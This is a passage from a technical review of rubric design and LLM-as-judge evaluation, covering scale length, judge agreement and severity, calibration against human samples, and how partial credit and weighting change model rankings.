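| *ResearchRubrics* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| *ResearchRubrics* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| *DRBench Pro* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| *DRBench Pro* | Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
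| *DRBench Pro* | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.45 |

All six comparisons still favor two levels after the adjustment. The gap shrinks in five of them but grows for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 0.24 to 0.28. In *ResearchRubrics*, average macro F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.55. It would have fallen to about 0.64 even if the graders had done equally well relative to guessing, so the change in the score expected from guessing accounts for roughly half of the drop. In *DRBench Pro*, it accounts for about 30%.

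The rest probably comes from the middle mark, which is uncommon in *ResearchRubrics*. Partial credit raised the three systems' overall scores by 6 to 8 percentage points, which implies that criteria with a middle mark carried roughly 12% to 16% of the weight. Macro F1 still counts that mark as a third of the total. If a model had an F1 of 0.75 for "satisfied", 0.70 for "not satisfied" and 0.20 for "partially satisfied", its macro F1 would be 0.55. A model that handles clear cases well can therefore still get a low three-level score because it handles unclear ones badly.

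The difficulty also depends on the grader. In *DRBench Pro*, DeepSeek agreed with the human reviewers more than Qwen did on a two-level scale, but less on a three-level scale. DeepSeek may have used "partially satisfied" differently from the reviewers, and clearer instructions might have corrected this.

In both tests, the graders chose among three marks and the researchers merged two of them afterwards. A grader with only two options may treat borderline answers differently, for instance by passing some that would otherwise have got the middle mark. The results therefore support merging the middle mark when calculating scores, but they don't show how well graders would agree on a two-level scale.

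The claim about discriminative power has less support. *ResearchRubrics* ranked its three systems in the same order with and without partial credit, but three systems are too few to show how well either version separates models of similar quality.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* gives a small example in which two people independently judged whether a model had recovered the correct answer. Their kappa was 0.68 for a yes-or-no judgment and 0.54 on a five-level scale. If the second kappa is unweighted, it counts ratings one level apart as full disagreements, which may explain part of the gap.

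### Evidence for keeping more levels

Exact agreement makes long scales look bad, while agreement within one level makes short scales look good. This table shows how often two raters would agree if both guessed, using every level equally often:

| Levels | Same score | Within one level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 78% |
| 4 | 25% | 63% |
| 5 | 20% | 52% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% |

Agreement within one level says little about a three-level scale, because only a 0 against a 2 counts as a miss.

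Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used *Autorubric*, a free software package for grading with rubrics, to test a model grader on 100 invented chatbot conversations. For factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, the model's mark matched the reference label 87% of the time. On four criteria with graded levels (satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity), it matched only 38% to 58% of the time but was within one level in 85% to 93% of cases. Guessing among four levels would give about 25% exact matches and 63% within one level, so the model did better than chance on both measures. For naturalness, quadratic weighted kappa was 0.72, higher than the plain kappa of 0.64 for factual accuracy.

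Rao and Callison-Burch caution against using these results to rank types of scale. Only one criterion had two levels, and facts may be easier to judge than satisfaction. A language model also wrote the reference labels, although a second round of annotation covered half of them. The wording of the levels could also matter. The helpfulness levels were "not", "slightly", "moderately" and "very" helpful, and a grader can't tell from those words where "slightly" ends and "moderately" begins.

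Pulipaka and colleagues chose their five-point scale after comparing scales with five to ten levels. Three language models scored 30 samples on each scale:

| Levels | Exact agreement | Spread of scores, relative to the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.0% | 0.073 |
| 6 | 34.5% | 0.095 |
| 7 | 33.3% | 0.080 |
| 8 | 10.0% | 0.113 |
| 9 | 6.7% | 0.096 |
| 10 | 13.3% | 0.088 |

Five levels did best on both exact agreement and relative spread, but five was the shortest scale compared, and short scales have an advantage in exact agreement. Relative spread is a fairer measure because it accounts for the length of the scale. Exact agreement for five and seven levels differed by only two samples out of 30. The comparison is a reason to avoid eight or more levels, but it can't show that five is better than three.

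For another part of the test, the same researchers chose three levels, based on whether a chatbot used all, some or none of the memories it needed to answer a question. These were the natural outcomes, and in a trial run the researchers found finer distinctions hard to validate.

The five-point scale recorded how severe the failures were, which a pass-or-fail verdict would have missed. Most models that failed on leakage tended to get a 4 rather than a 5, so the most extreme failures were less common. The main results used the simple failure rate, but the researchers could report both measures because they had collected the detailed scores first.

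The best number of levels depends on the criterion. Two are usually enough when a criterion checks a single fact, such as whether the answer warns about birth defects. A score for the accuracy of a whole answer needs at least three levels to separate a harmless slip from a dangerous error. Five can work for severity if the rubric describes each level well enough for raters to tell them apart.

Researchers who are unsure how many levels to use can start with more and merge some later, since splitting a level would require grading the answers again. They should decide which levels to merge before comparing models, so that they can't choose the merge that favors the model they prefer.

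### The numbers attached to the levels

A study from January 2026 seems at first to settle the question in favor of short scales. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items. There were 25 items from each of six collections, which covered tasks such as comparing the meaning of sentences, detecting toxic statements and rating chatbot answers. Everyone scored every item three times, from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The researchers then measured agreement between the students' average and the models' average with an ICC:

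| Range | Agreement between students and models |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 |

However, raters could use fractions on all three scales, so 3.7 out of 5 was the same as 7.4 out of 10 or 74 out of 100. The study therefore varied the range of the numbers, not the number of levels, and can't show that six levels are better than 11 or 101. Agreement also didn't steadily rise or fall as the range grew, because it was lowest on the 0–10 scale.

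The best range also varied by task. Agreement was highest on 0–5 for four of the six collections, on 0–100 for comparing sentences and on 0–10 for chatbot answers. With only 25 items per collection, some of these differences could be due to chance.

The models' scores depended partly on the range of the scale. Li and colleagues converted the scores to a common range and compared those each model gave the same items on different scales. The average ICC was 0.95 for detecting toxic statements but only 0.74 for rating chatbot answers. A 4 out of 5 in one study may therefore not equal an 8 out of 10 in another, even if the same model graded both.

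Model graders' scores also depend on which end of the scale has the high numbers. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors* (2026) reversed the numbering of the levels but kept each level's description, then converted the scores back to the original numbering. For comparison, it also repeated the original grading unchanged. Across 35 combinations of model and test, the converted scores never matched the original scores better than the repeat did, and every model was affected to some degree.

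Reversed scales, where lower numbers are better, can also confuse people. The main text of *PersistBench* defines a 1 on its three-point scale as correct use of all relevant memories and a 3 as no use of them, but an appendix describes a 3 as proper use. A rubric should state next to the scale which end is good, and preferably give higher numbers to better answers.

### Wording the criteria

Short examples seem to help graders apply a criterion. *ResearchRubrics* compared criteria with and without a few examples in parentheses, such as the name of a relevant study or policy. The examples raised agreement between model and expert grades, measured by macro F1, by 1 to 4 points.

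When a language model rewrote the criteria at greater length, adding qualifications and examples, macro F1 fell by 15 to 22 points. With two levels, it fell to between 0.51 and 0.56, hardly better than guessing. The baseline scores match those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so both tests probably used only that grader.

The developers suspect that the rewriting changed what the criteria meant. Suppose the original criterion is "warns against whole peanuts" and the rewritten one is "clearly explains the risk of whole peanuts and other choking hazards, with suitable alternatives". An answer that says "never whole" meets the first but not the second. If the experts had marked the reports using the original wording, the model was grading against a different requirement. The result is a good reason not to let a model expand a rubric unchecked, but it doesn't prove that length alone causes disagreement.

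In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) kept people's scores fixed and edited only the instructions for model graders. They used student essays and answers to written instructions. Providing representative examples, adding context and scoring each criterion in a separate request tended to raise the model graders' agreement with people, while more complex rubrics tended to lower it.

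The same prompt edits can help one model and hurt another. On one set of essays, adding extra context and three examples (a high, a medium and a low score) to separate requests improved GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores on all five qualities, including a rise from 0.36 to 0.47 for spelling, grammar and other conventions. These additions significantly lowered the correlation for Meta's Llama 3.1 on three of the five. Research teams should therefore test the wording again when they change grading models.

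Who writes a checklist also matters. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had preferred one to the other. They chose difficult cases, such as pairs where the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Models picked the preferred answer 27 percentage points more often with a checklist written by people than with one the models had written themselves.

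Two human writers drafted each checklist independently, and a senior reviewer combined their drafts and removed anything subjective. Each item was a yes-or-no question about a single requirement, and most checklists had four to six items. The writers hadn't seen the answers, so they couldn't tailor the items to one they liked. They also included requirements that the request only implied, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people. According to Zhang and colleagues, models struggle most with these unstated requirements.

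A criterion's wording can also hint at the verdict. Almost any sensible chatbot will meet the criterion "does not recommend whole peanuts", so a grader could mark it as met without reading closely. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) investigates whether a criterion's text alone contains these clues. Han and Kim cite other recent work in which rubric wording influenced model scores.

### Rewriting a vague scale

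Many studies define accuracy with three short labels: 0 for inaccurate, 1 for partly accurate and 2 for accurate. A more usable version would say how much an error matters and give an example at each level:

| Score | Vague anchor | Rewritten anchor | Example about peanut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Accurate | Every statement is true, or any error is too small to change what this reader would do | All the advice is right, but the chatbot calls peanuts tree nuts |
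| 1 | Partly accurate | The main answer is right, but a false statement could change what this reader does, without likely harm | The age and form are right, but the chatbot says babies can't digest cold peanut butter |
| 0 | Inaccurate | The main answer is wrong, or following a false statement could cause harm | The age is right, but the chatbot says whole peanuts are fine |

If two descriptions fit, the lower score applies. The rubric also needs a few rules for cases that the anchors don't settle:

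- Check statements against current advice, and treat an outdated claim as false.
- Score vagueness under relevance, not accuracy.
- Score omissions under completeness. If an omission makes the remaining advice wrong for the person who asked, treat that advice as a false statement.
- If the chatbot declines to answer, mark the answer "not attempted" instead of giving it a 0.
- If two scores still seem equally reasonable, record both.

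Under the vague scale, a rater could reasonably have given a 1 to all five flawed peanut answers described earlier. The new scale separates them:

| Flaw | New accuracy score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calls peanuts tree nuts | 2 | The parent would do the same thing |
| Says whole peanuts are fine | 0 | The baby could choke |
| Leaves out eczema and egg allergy | 2 | The answer loses points for completeness |
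| Says to wait until age three | 0 | The main answer is wrong |
| Says "sometime in the first year, in a safe form" | 2 | The answer loses points for relevance |

The rewritten anchors still require judgment. If an answer wrongly calls peanut a tree nut, a parent whose older child is allergic to tree nuts might avoid peanut, so the same error could deserve a 1. The anchors therefore refer to "this reader", and the question should include any facts that would affect the score.

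Nobody has tested these anchors. Before the main study, two or more raters should independently score about 20 answers that won't be part of it, then compare their scores level by level. If one rater often gives a 1 where another gives a 2, they can add one of the disputed answers to the rubric as an example, with the agreed score and the reason for it, and try again on new answers.

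## Language models as raters

Researchers call a language model that rates answers an LLM judge. LLM judges can score far more answers than people have time to read, but even a consistent judge can apply a rubric differently from the people who wrote it.

### How a judge produces a score

A program sends the judge model a prompt with the rubric, the question, the answer and sometimes a reference answer, and the model returns a score. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a test of how models handle questions about cause and effect, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 480 answers on a scale of 0 to 3. The prompt contained the full rubric, and a limit on output length restricted the judge's reply to a single digit.

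*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests which values AI agents act on. Its judge must score each rubric item 0, 1 or 2 according to that item's anchors, list the steps in the agent's work that support the score, and explain the score in one sentence.

An explanation helps people check a score, but the two can contradict each other. Han and Kim tested a criterion that a reply meets only if it contains no follow-up questions to the user. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a reply consisting only of follow-up questions. The model correctly explained that the reply failed, then marked the criterion as met.

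The program can send the judge the whole rubric at once or make a separate request for each criterion. Separate requests reduce the halo effect but cost more, because the judge rereads the answer each time. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, sending whole rubrics cut costs by almost half for two judges and by about a fifth for another. The study's main conclusions were the same with both methods.

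Scoring each answer in its own prompt also avoids position bias, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) points out. When a judge compares two answers side by side, their order can affect its choice.

Some early judges averaged over several possible scores. G-Eval, a method that Yang Liu and colleagues published in 2023, weighted each score by the probability that the model would give it:

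Score = sum of (level × probability of that level)

If a model has a 60% chance of giving a 2, a 30% chance of giving a 1 and a 10% chance of giving a 0, the weighted score is 1.2 + 0.3, or 1.5. Taking only the most likely score would give a 2 and hide the model's uncertainty. Many later studies, including Han and Kim's, use the single score that the model writes.

Researchers can also run the same judge several times, or use a panel of judges, and take the average or majority score. Repeated runs cancel out some of a judge's random variation. A panel can also correct individual judges' errors, but only if its members make different ones. If three judges are each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no decisions, their majority is wrong on 10.4% when their errors are independent, but still on 20% when they are all wrong on the same decisions.

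Judges share many errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared three language models with Jev, a cheaper kind of model that returns a probability for each permitted score and writes no text. On the ordinal scales, the language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, while independent errors would have produced about 50%. No panel of judges was significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

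### Agreement with itself, with other judges and with people

A judge's reliability can mean three different things: that it gives the same score when it grades an answer again, that other judges give the same score, or that people do. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, a test of AI systems that work on software, measured all three. Their judges marked checklist items as met or not met:

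| Agreement | Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| With itself | Claude Opus 4.5, five runs on the same 30 answers | 0.983 |
| With other judges | Three pairs of models, 1,306 decisions | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| With people | Three models, 200 decisions | 0.78 to 0.88 |

These figures are high, partly because experts had already removed checklist items that at least two of three reviewers found invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. The rows are based on different samples and some different models, so the small differences between the last two mean little.

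Some judges score more consistently than others. Han and Kim had five judges score some news summaries three times on a five-point scale. When they compared the runs in pairs, GPT-6 Luna's scores differed 24.6% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5's only 2.2%. They ran Haiku at a temperature of 0, a setting that minimizes variation in a model's output.

A judge can be perfectly consistent and still be useless. For example, one that gives every answer a 2 will always agree with itself and with any other judge that does the same. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a less extreme case in which two small models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

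### The Thai bar-exam study

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, three language models (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) agreed with each other much more than three human examiners did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 compared with 0.36. All six scored the same 15 candidates' answers, five to each of three questions, and had the same question, official grading rules and reference answer for each.

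Nearly all of the gap came from three answers to one question, all with the omission described earlier: the right conclusion without the decisive section of the law. The grading rules allow 7 or 8 points for a correct conclusion with good reasoning and at most 1 point if the reasoning is unusable, but they don't specify which applies when this kind of citation is missing. Examiner A chose the low band, and the other two examiners gave much higher scores:

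| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

The models named the relevant section in all nine of their explanations, so they hadn't simply overlooked the omission. They just deducted less for it than Examiner A did. Without these answers, the examiners agreed almost as well as the models:

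| Answers included | Alpha, examiners | Alpha, models |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Without the three contested answers | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Without any answers to that question | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The sample is tiny, and across all 15 answers the examiners' 95% confidence interval (−0.09 to 0.71) overlaps the models' (0.54 to 0.91). But the study tested 23 more models on the same answers. Of the 26 models, 22 scored the contested answers near the range used by Examiners B and C, and three scored between that range and Examiner A's. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to Examiner A, with an average score of 2.33, but didn't consistently score in A's range.

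A researcher who used only models would probably have concluded that the grading rules were clear. Examiner A may have been too harsh, but the rules allow that reading, and only the human panel revealed the gap. Choosing the judge that best matches the examiners' average wouldn't help, because that method favors the majority's reading.

### *Agreement Without Alignment*

In an October 2026 study, Han and Kim had a model rewrite the rubric clauses on which judges disagreed. If this made judges score more like people, researchers could repair rubrics without paying people to score more answers.

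The panel had five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They scored items from three datasets that already had human ratings:

- SummEval: 400 news summaries, which experts had rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities.
- HealthBench: 1,000 cases in which physicians had marked whether a chatbot's reply met a criterion.
- USR Topical-Chat: 360 replies in conversations, which people had rated on six qualities.

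Claude Opus 5.5 also edited the rubrics, which had 75 clauses, including some that the editor had split out. The judges applied every clause to a fifth of the material, and the researchers selected the 23 clauses that caused the most disagreement, limiting how many came from any one criterion. The editor rewrote each of these once, after reading the disputed items and the judges' reasons. Where possible, the researchers added examples that all five judges had passed or failed. They did not use the human ratings in any of these steps.

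The judges then scored the remaining material with the original rubrics, the rewritten ones and several others, including a control. For the control, the editor rewrote 23 clauses chosen at random from those the researchers had not picked, using the same instructions and the same rule for adding examples. The control was necessary because almost any rewrite that adds examples might raise agreement. If rewriting the contested clauses raised agreement more, that would show that the choice of clauses mattered.

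Before the main run, Han and Kim decided to count a change in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. After 129,770 requests, they had these results for the rewritten rubrics:

| Dataset | Alpha between judges, against the original | Alpha between judges, against the control | Agreement with people, against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
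| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR Topical-Chat | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

Only the two changes in alpha on SummEval met the standard. Alpha rose there from 0.577 to 0.646, while the control's was 0.572, so rewriting arbitrary clauses had almost no effect. The rank correlation between the judges' average scores and the experts' fell from 0.501 to 0.494, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). None of the changes in agreement with people was significant after correction for the number of tests.

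The rewriting could make judges agree on the wrong interpretation. If they split over whether a vague but true answer deserves a 1 or a 2 for accuracy, the editor might settle on a 1. If the experts had been giving such answers a 2, the judges would now all agree on a score that differs from the experts'.

The control results fit this explanation, though weakly. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after the editor rewrote the contested clauses than after it rewrote the random ones, but each difference could be due to chance.

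The other two datasets were weaker tests. The editor changed only five of HealthBench's 34 criteria, which affected 15% of the cases, and physicians often disagree about whether replies meet HealthBench's criteria. The judges already agreed well on several USR qualities. Three of the five judges were Claude models, like the editor, so they may have understood its wording in the same way. The study was designed only to detect a change in agreement with people, not to prove that agreement stayed the same.

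Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between judges to find unclear clauses, then using human ratings or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

### Lenient and strict judges

Judges can differ from people in severity, just as human raters differ from each other. In *Agent-ValueBench*, three psychologists scored 100 examples of agents' work with the same rubrics as the judge. The judge's scores matched theirs on 91.8% of 1,080 items. In the most common disagreement, the psychologists gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2. Dong and colleagues concluded that the judge sometimes gave too much credit for partly met criteria. The psychologists had instructions to give the lower score when the evidence was ambiguous, which may explain some of the difference.

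*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap on a set of legal tasks. People marked 47.1% of the criteria as met, while the language model judges marked 55.6% to 62.9% as met.

Chen and colleagues also tried dropping the criteria on which judges often disagreed. They estimated the reliability of each criterion as follows:

Reliability = (1 + cases in which all judges agreed) ÷ (2 + all cases)

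The strictest setting kept only criteria with an agreement score of at least 0.80. A criterion on which all the judges agreed in nine cases out of ten scores (9 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or 0.83, and is kept, while one with eight out of ten scores 0.75 and is removed. On the legal tasks, this filter raised kappa between the judges' majority and people from 0.604 to 0.743, but it didn't fully remove the difference in severity. In one set of financial tasks, it removed more than half of the criteria, some of which may have been hard to judge because they covered something important and subtle.

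In other studies, the judges were stricter than people. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three judges with experts on research plans. The judges agreed with 89% to 98% of the experts' "not met" marks, but only 22% to 49% of their "met" marks. The study suggests that the judges treated partly met requirements differently from the experts. The judge in *Agent-ValueBench* also differed from the psychologists on partly met requirements, but it was more lenient than they were.

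*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also found that Jev and the three language models were stricter than people, giving lower average scores on six of seven sets of ordinal ratings. The gap was largest for essays by English learners, where 36.3% of the human labels were a 4 or 5, compared with at most 4.2% of each judge's scores. The researchers had rounded the average human rating up when it fell halfway between two scores, which made the gap look larger.

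Researchers therefore can't assume that a judge is lenient and subtract a standard amount from its scores. They need to measure its severity with their own rubric and type of answer. They should also avoid using a model to grade its own answers, because judges tend to favor text they generated. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, the judge was also one of the models tested, so the author, an econometrics expert, scored answers without seeing the judge's scores. Kappa was 0.786, and the two sets of scores never differed by more than one point.

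### The case for LLM judges

The strongest argument for using language models as judges is their low cost and speed. Han and Kim's 129,770 requests took about 24 hours and cost $236.69, or less than a fifth of a cent each. At one minute per score, a person would need more than 2,100 hours, about a year of full-time work.

Judges also don't get tired, and researchers can run the same judge on next year's models, as long as the judge hasn't changed. A company can update a model without changing its name, so Raghavendra and colleagues recommend fixing the exact version and comparing only scores from the same judge.

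On some criteria, a judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. This table shows average quadratic weighted kappas from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* for Jev and the three language models. The last column compares each human rater with the average of the others.

| Material | Judges with each other | Judges with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
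| Essays by English learners | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single chatbot replies | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole chatbot conversations | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| AI assistants' replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | Not available |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies in Topical-Chat | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Replies in PersonaChat | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

In four of the six rows with both figures, the judges matched the human raters better than individual raters matched their colleagues. The judges had a slight advantage, because the researchers compared them with the average of all the raters but compared each rater with the average of the others, which is less steady. In every row, the judges also agreed with each other more than with people. Mistakes the judges share could cause this, but so could random errors in the human ratings.

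*ResearchRubrics* and Li and colleagues' comparison of scales also found fairly good agreement between models and people.

But agreement with people doesn't prove that a judge is measuring the intended quality. For the long answers in the table, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer matched the human label 68.1% of the time, and none of the judges did significantly better. For the AI assistants' replies, giving every reply the most common score for each criterion would have been right 60% of the time, more often than any of the four judges. Studies should report simple comparisons like these alongside the judge's agreement with people.

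### What a human-checked sample can correct

Suppose a judge has scored 1,000 answers from 0 to 2, and people check a random sample of 100:

| | People give 0 | People give 1 | People give 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge gives 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge gives 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Judge gives 2 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

The judge's average for this sample is 1.6, and the human raters' average is 1.4. The researchers can therefore lower the judge's average for all 1,000 answers by about 0.2, with a margin of error of about 0.08.

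They can't correct the individual scores in the same way. The judge gave a 2 to 70 answers in the sample, and 20 of those should have had a 1, so about 200 of the roughly 700 top scores in the full set are probably too high. The sample doesn't show which ones. To find them, someone would have to read the top-scoring answers, or the judge would have to provide more than a single number.

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, tested both approaches with GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. They used 200 human-scored examples to adjust the judge's overall scores to the human scale. They also built a fuller system, in which the judge marks a fixed checklist and cites evidence from the text, and a formula fitted to the same number of examples turns the marks into a score. The figures are quadratic weighted kappas with human scores on new texts:

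| Material | Overall score | Overall score, adjusted | Checklist system, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Essays by English learners | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Descriptions of data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The adjustment helped every time, and 100 examples worked nearly as well as 200 for the overall scores. But the adjustment couldn't make up for a judge that failed to distinguish good texts from bad ones. The checklist system generally did better, probably because its marks contain more information about each text. Hong and colleagues warn that a new rubric or subject may require a new set of human-scored examples.

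A correction can also be wrong for some of the chatbots in a study. If all 20 inflated scores in the example had gone to one chatbot, subtracting 0.2 from every chatbot's average would penalize the others for an error that didn't affect them. The sample should therefore include enough answers from each chatbot to check each one's scores separately.

Small samples can also miss rare errors. If a judge misses a dangerous statement in one answer out of 100, a random sample of 100 answers has about a 37% chance of containing no such case. To catch dangerous errors, people should also check answers selected for their higher risk, such as those about drug doses.

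Comparing only the scores can hide disagreement about the reasons for them. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a test of how models behave under pressure, people and a language model judge scored conversations from 1 to 5 and marked the good and bad behaviors they found. Their scores were often similar. The judge's choices matched the human majority fairly well for good behaviors, with an F1 of 0.69, but the F1 for bad behaviors was only 0.11. Unclear descriptions of the behaviors or a form that was hard to use may have caused the disagreement. Scores alone would not have shown this problem, so people who check a judge's work should also record what they found wrong with each answer.

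## How scoring choices change the ranking of models

To rank models, researchers have to turn hundreds of separate scores from raters into one number for each model. They have to decide how much a middle score is worth, how to weight the criteria, how to combine different raters' scores and what to do about missing answers. These choices can change which model ranks first, even if every rater's scores stay the same.

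Suppose raters score two models' answers to the same 100 questions for accuracy:

| | Score of 2 | Score of 1 | Score of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Model Y | 35 | 60 | 5 |

X is fully correct more often, and Y is rarely completely wrong. Five reasonable rules give these results:

| Rule | X | Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 1.20 | 1.30 | Y |
| Median score | 1.5 | 1 | X |
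| Share of answers with a 2 | 50% | 35% | X |
| Share of answers with at least a 1 | 70% | 95% | Y |
| Chance of beating a random answer from the other model | 33.5% | 35.5% | Y |

The right choice depends on who will use the answers. A pharmacist who checks every answer loses little when one is wrong and may prefer X, while a patient who acts on answers without checking them is probably safer with Y.

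### The value of partial credit

Let a fully correct answer be worth 1, a wrong answer 0 and a partly correct answer w. The average scores are then:

X = 0.50 + 0.20w

Y = 0.35 + 0.60w

Models X and Y score the same when 0.15 = 0.40w, where w is the credit for a partly correct answer as a fraction of full credit. This gives w = 0.375. X leads if w is lower, and Y leads if it is higher. Averaging scores of 0, 1 and 2 gives partly correct answers half credit (w = 0.5), so Y leads. *SleuthBench* counts partly correct answers as wrong (w = 0), and under that rule X would lead by 15 points.

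Penalizing wrong answers can affect rankings in the same way as giving partial credit. AA-Omniscience gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a partly correct one and −1 for a wrong one. Because 0 is halfway between 1 and −1, this rule ranks models in the same order as giving half credit for partly correct answers (w = 0.5). Y would lead by 0.30 to 0.20. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 0.6 points instead of 1, the two models would tie at 0.32.

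The target number of facts, K, can similarly change which answer has the higher F1 score. The long answer B scored higher than the short answer A only when K was above 5.

### When the order is safe

The average can also be written in terms of the share of answers at or above each level:

Average = w × (share with at least a 1) + (1 − w) × (share with a 2)

In a hypothetical comparison, model X scores at least 1 on 70% of its answers and 2 on 50%, while model Y scores at least 1 on 95% and 2 on 35%. If the overall score gives weight w to the share of answers scoring at least 1 and 1 − w to the share scoring 2, X gets 0.70w + 0.50(1 − w) and Y gets 0.95w + 0.35(1 − w). Y ranks higher when w is above 0.375, and X when it is below.

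If one model had the larger share in both cases, it would lead at every w between 0 and 1. The same is true of longer scales. The order of two models stays the same for every increasing set of values assigned to the levels only if one model has at least as large a share of answers at or above each level as the other, a condition statisticians call stochastic dominance.

The earlier chatbots A and B meet this condition. Both got a 2 on 60 answers, but A got at least a 1 on 90 and B on only 70. B can't rank ahead of A as long as higher scores are worth more points.

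Readers can check this if a study publishes the number of answers at each level. If neither model dominates, the study should report the value of w at which the order changes. *ResearchRubrics* found the same order of three systems with w at 0 and at 0.5. Scores change linearly with w, so that order also holds for every value in between.

### Averages and thresholds

Many researchers report the share of answers above some threshold because it is easy to explain, but a threshold that is too low hides differences between good and mediocre systems. *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation* (2002) made this objection to TREC's search tests, which counted a document as relevant if a single sentence in it related to the request.

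When Voorhees set a high threshold and counted only the highly relevant documents, the results could be unstable because there were few of them. When only the best page for each topic counted, the results varied widely depending on which assessor had chosen it.

Small scoring changes can also alter chatbot rankings when top marks are rare. If one model gets six top scores and another gets four, lowering one of the first model's top scores and raising one of the second model's lower scores to the top produces a tie.

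Voorhees found that a graded measure, discounted cumulative gain, was more stable. It uses all the relevance judgments, but gives more credit for highly relevant documents and less for documents lower in the results. A mean of chatbot scores also uses every level, so it is usually steadier than the share of top scores. Researchers have to choose a value for each level to calculate the mean. A threshold involves the same choice, since counting only the twos means setting w at 0.

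### Weights on accuracy and readability

In the study of advice on HIV drugs, Huang and colleagues gave five criteria equal weight. DeepSeek came first with 4.47 out of 5, followed by Qwen with 4.33 and Kimi with 4.24. Here are the three chatbots' scores for accuracy and clarity, with two ways of combining them:

| Chatbot | Accuracy | Clarity | Equal weights | 90% accuracy, 10% clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
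| DeepSeek | 4.31 | 4.76 | 4.54 | 4.36 |
| Kimi | 4.44 | 4.24 | 4.34 | 4.42 |
| Qwen | 4.29 | 4.89 | 4.59 | 4.35 |

Qwen leads when accuracy has less than about 81% of the weight, and Kimi leads above that. DeepSeek, the overall winner, doesn't lead at any weighting of these two criteria. Its lead over Qwen in the full ranking comes mostly from completeness (4.91 against 4.33).

A weighted average also lets high scores for relevance and readability offset a dangerous error. In the HIV study, ChatGPT answered that patients could take ainuovirine with meals, although food raises its level in the blood and the risk of side effects. On a 0-to-2 scale, a rater could give an answer like that a 0 for accuracy and a 2 for both relevance and readability. With equal weights, it would average 1.33, more than an answer that scored 1 on every criterion. One way to prevent this is to rank only the models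 whose share of seriously wrong answers stays below a set limit.

Checklist scoring can give some questions more weight than others without anyone intending it. Suppose one question has 4 requirements and another has 16. Model M meets all 4 requirements for the first question and 8 for the second, while model N meets 1 and 14. If researchers pool the requirements, N leads with 75% to M's 60%. If they calculate a percentage for each question and then average the two, M leads with 75% to N's 56%. Pooling gives the question with the longer checklist four times as much weight, whether or not it is more important.

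### One overall score or many small ones

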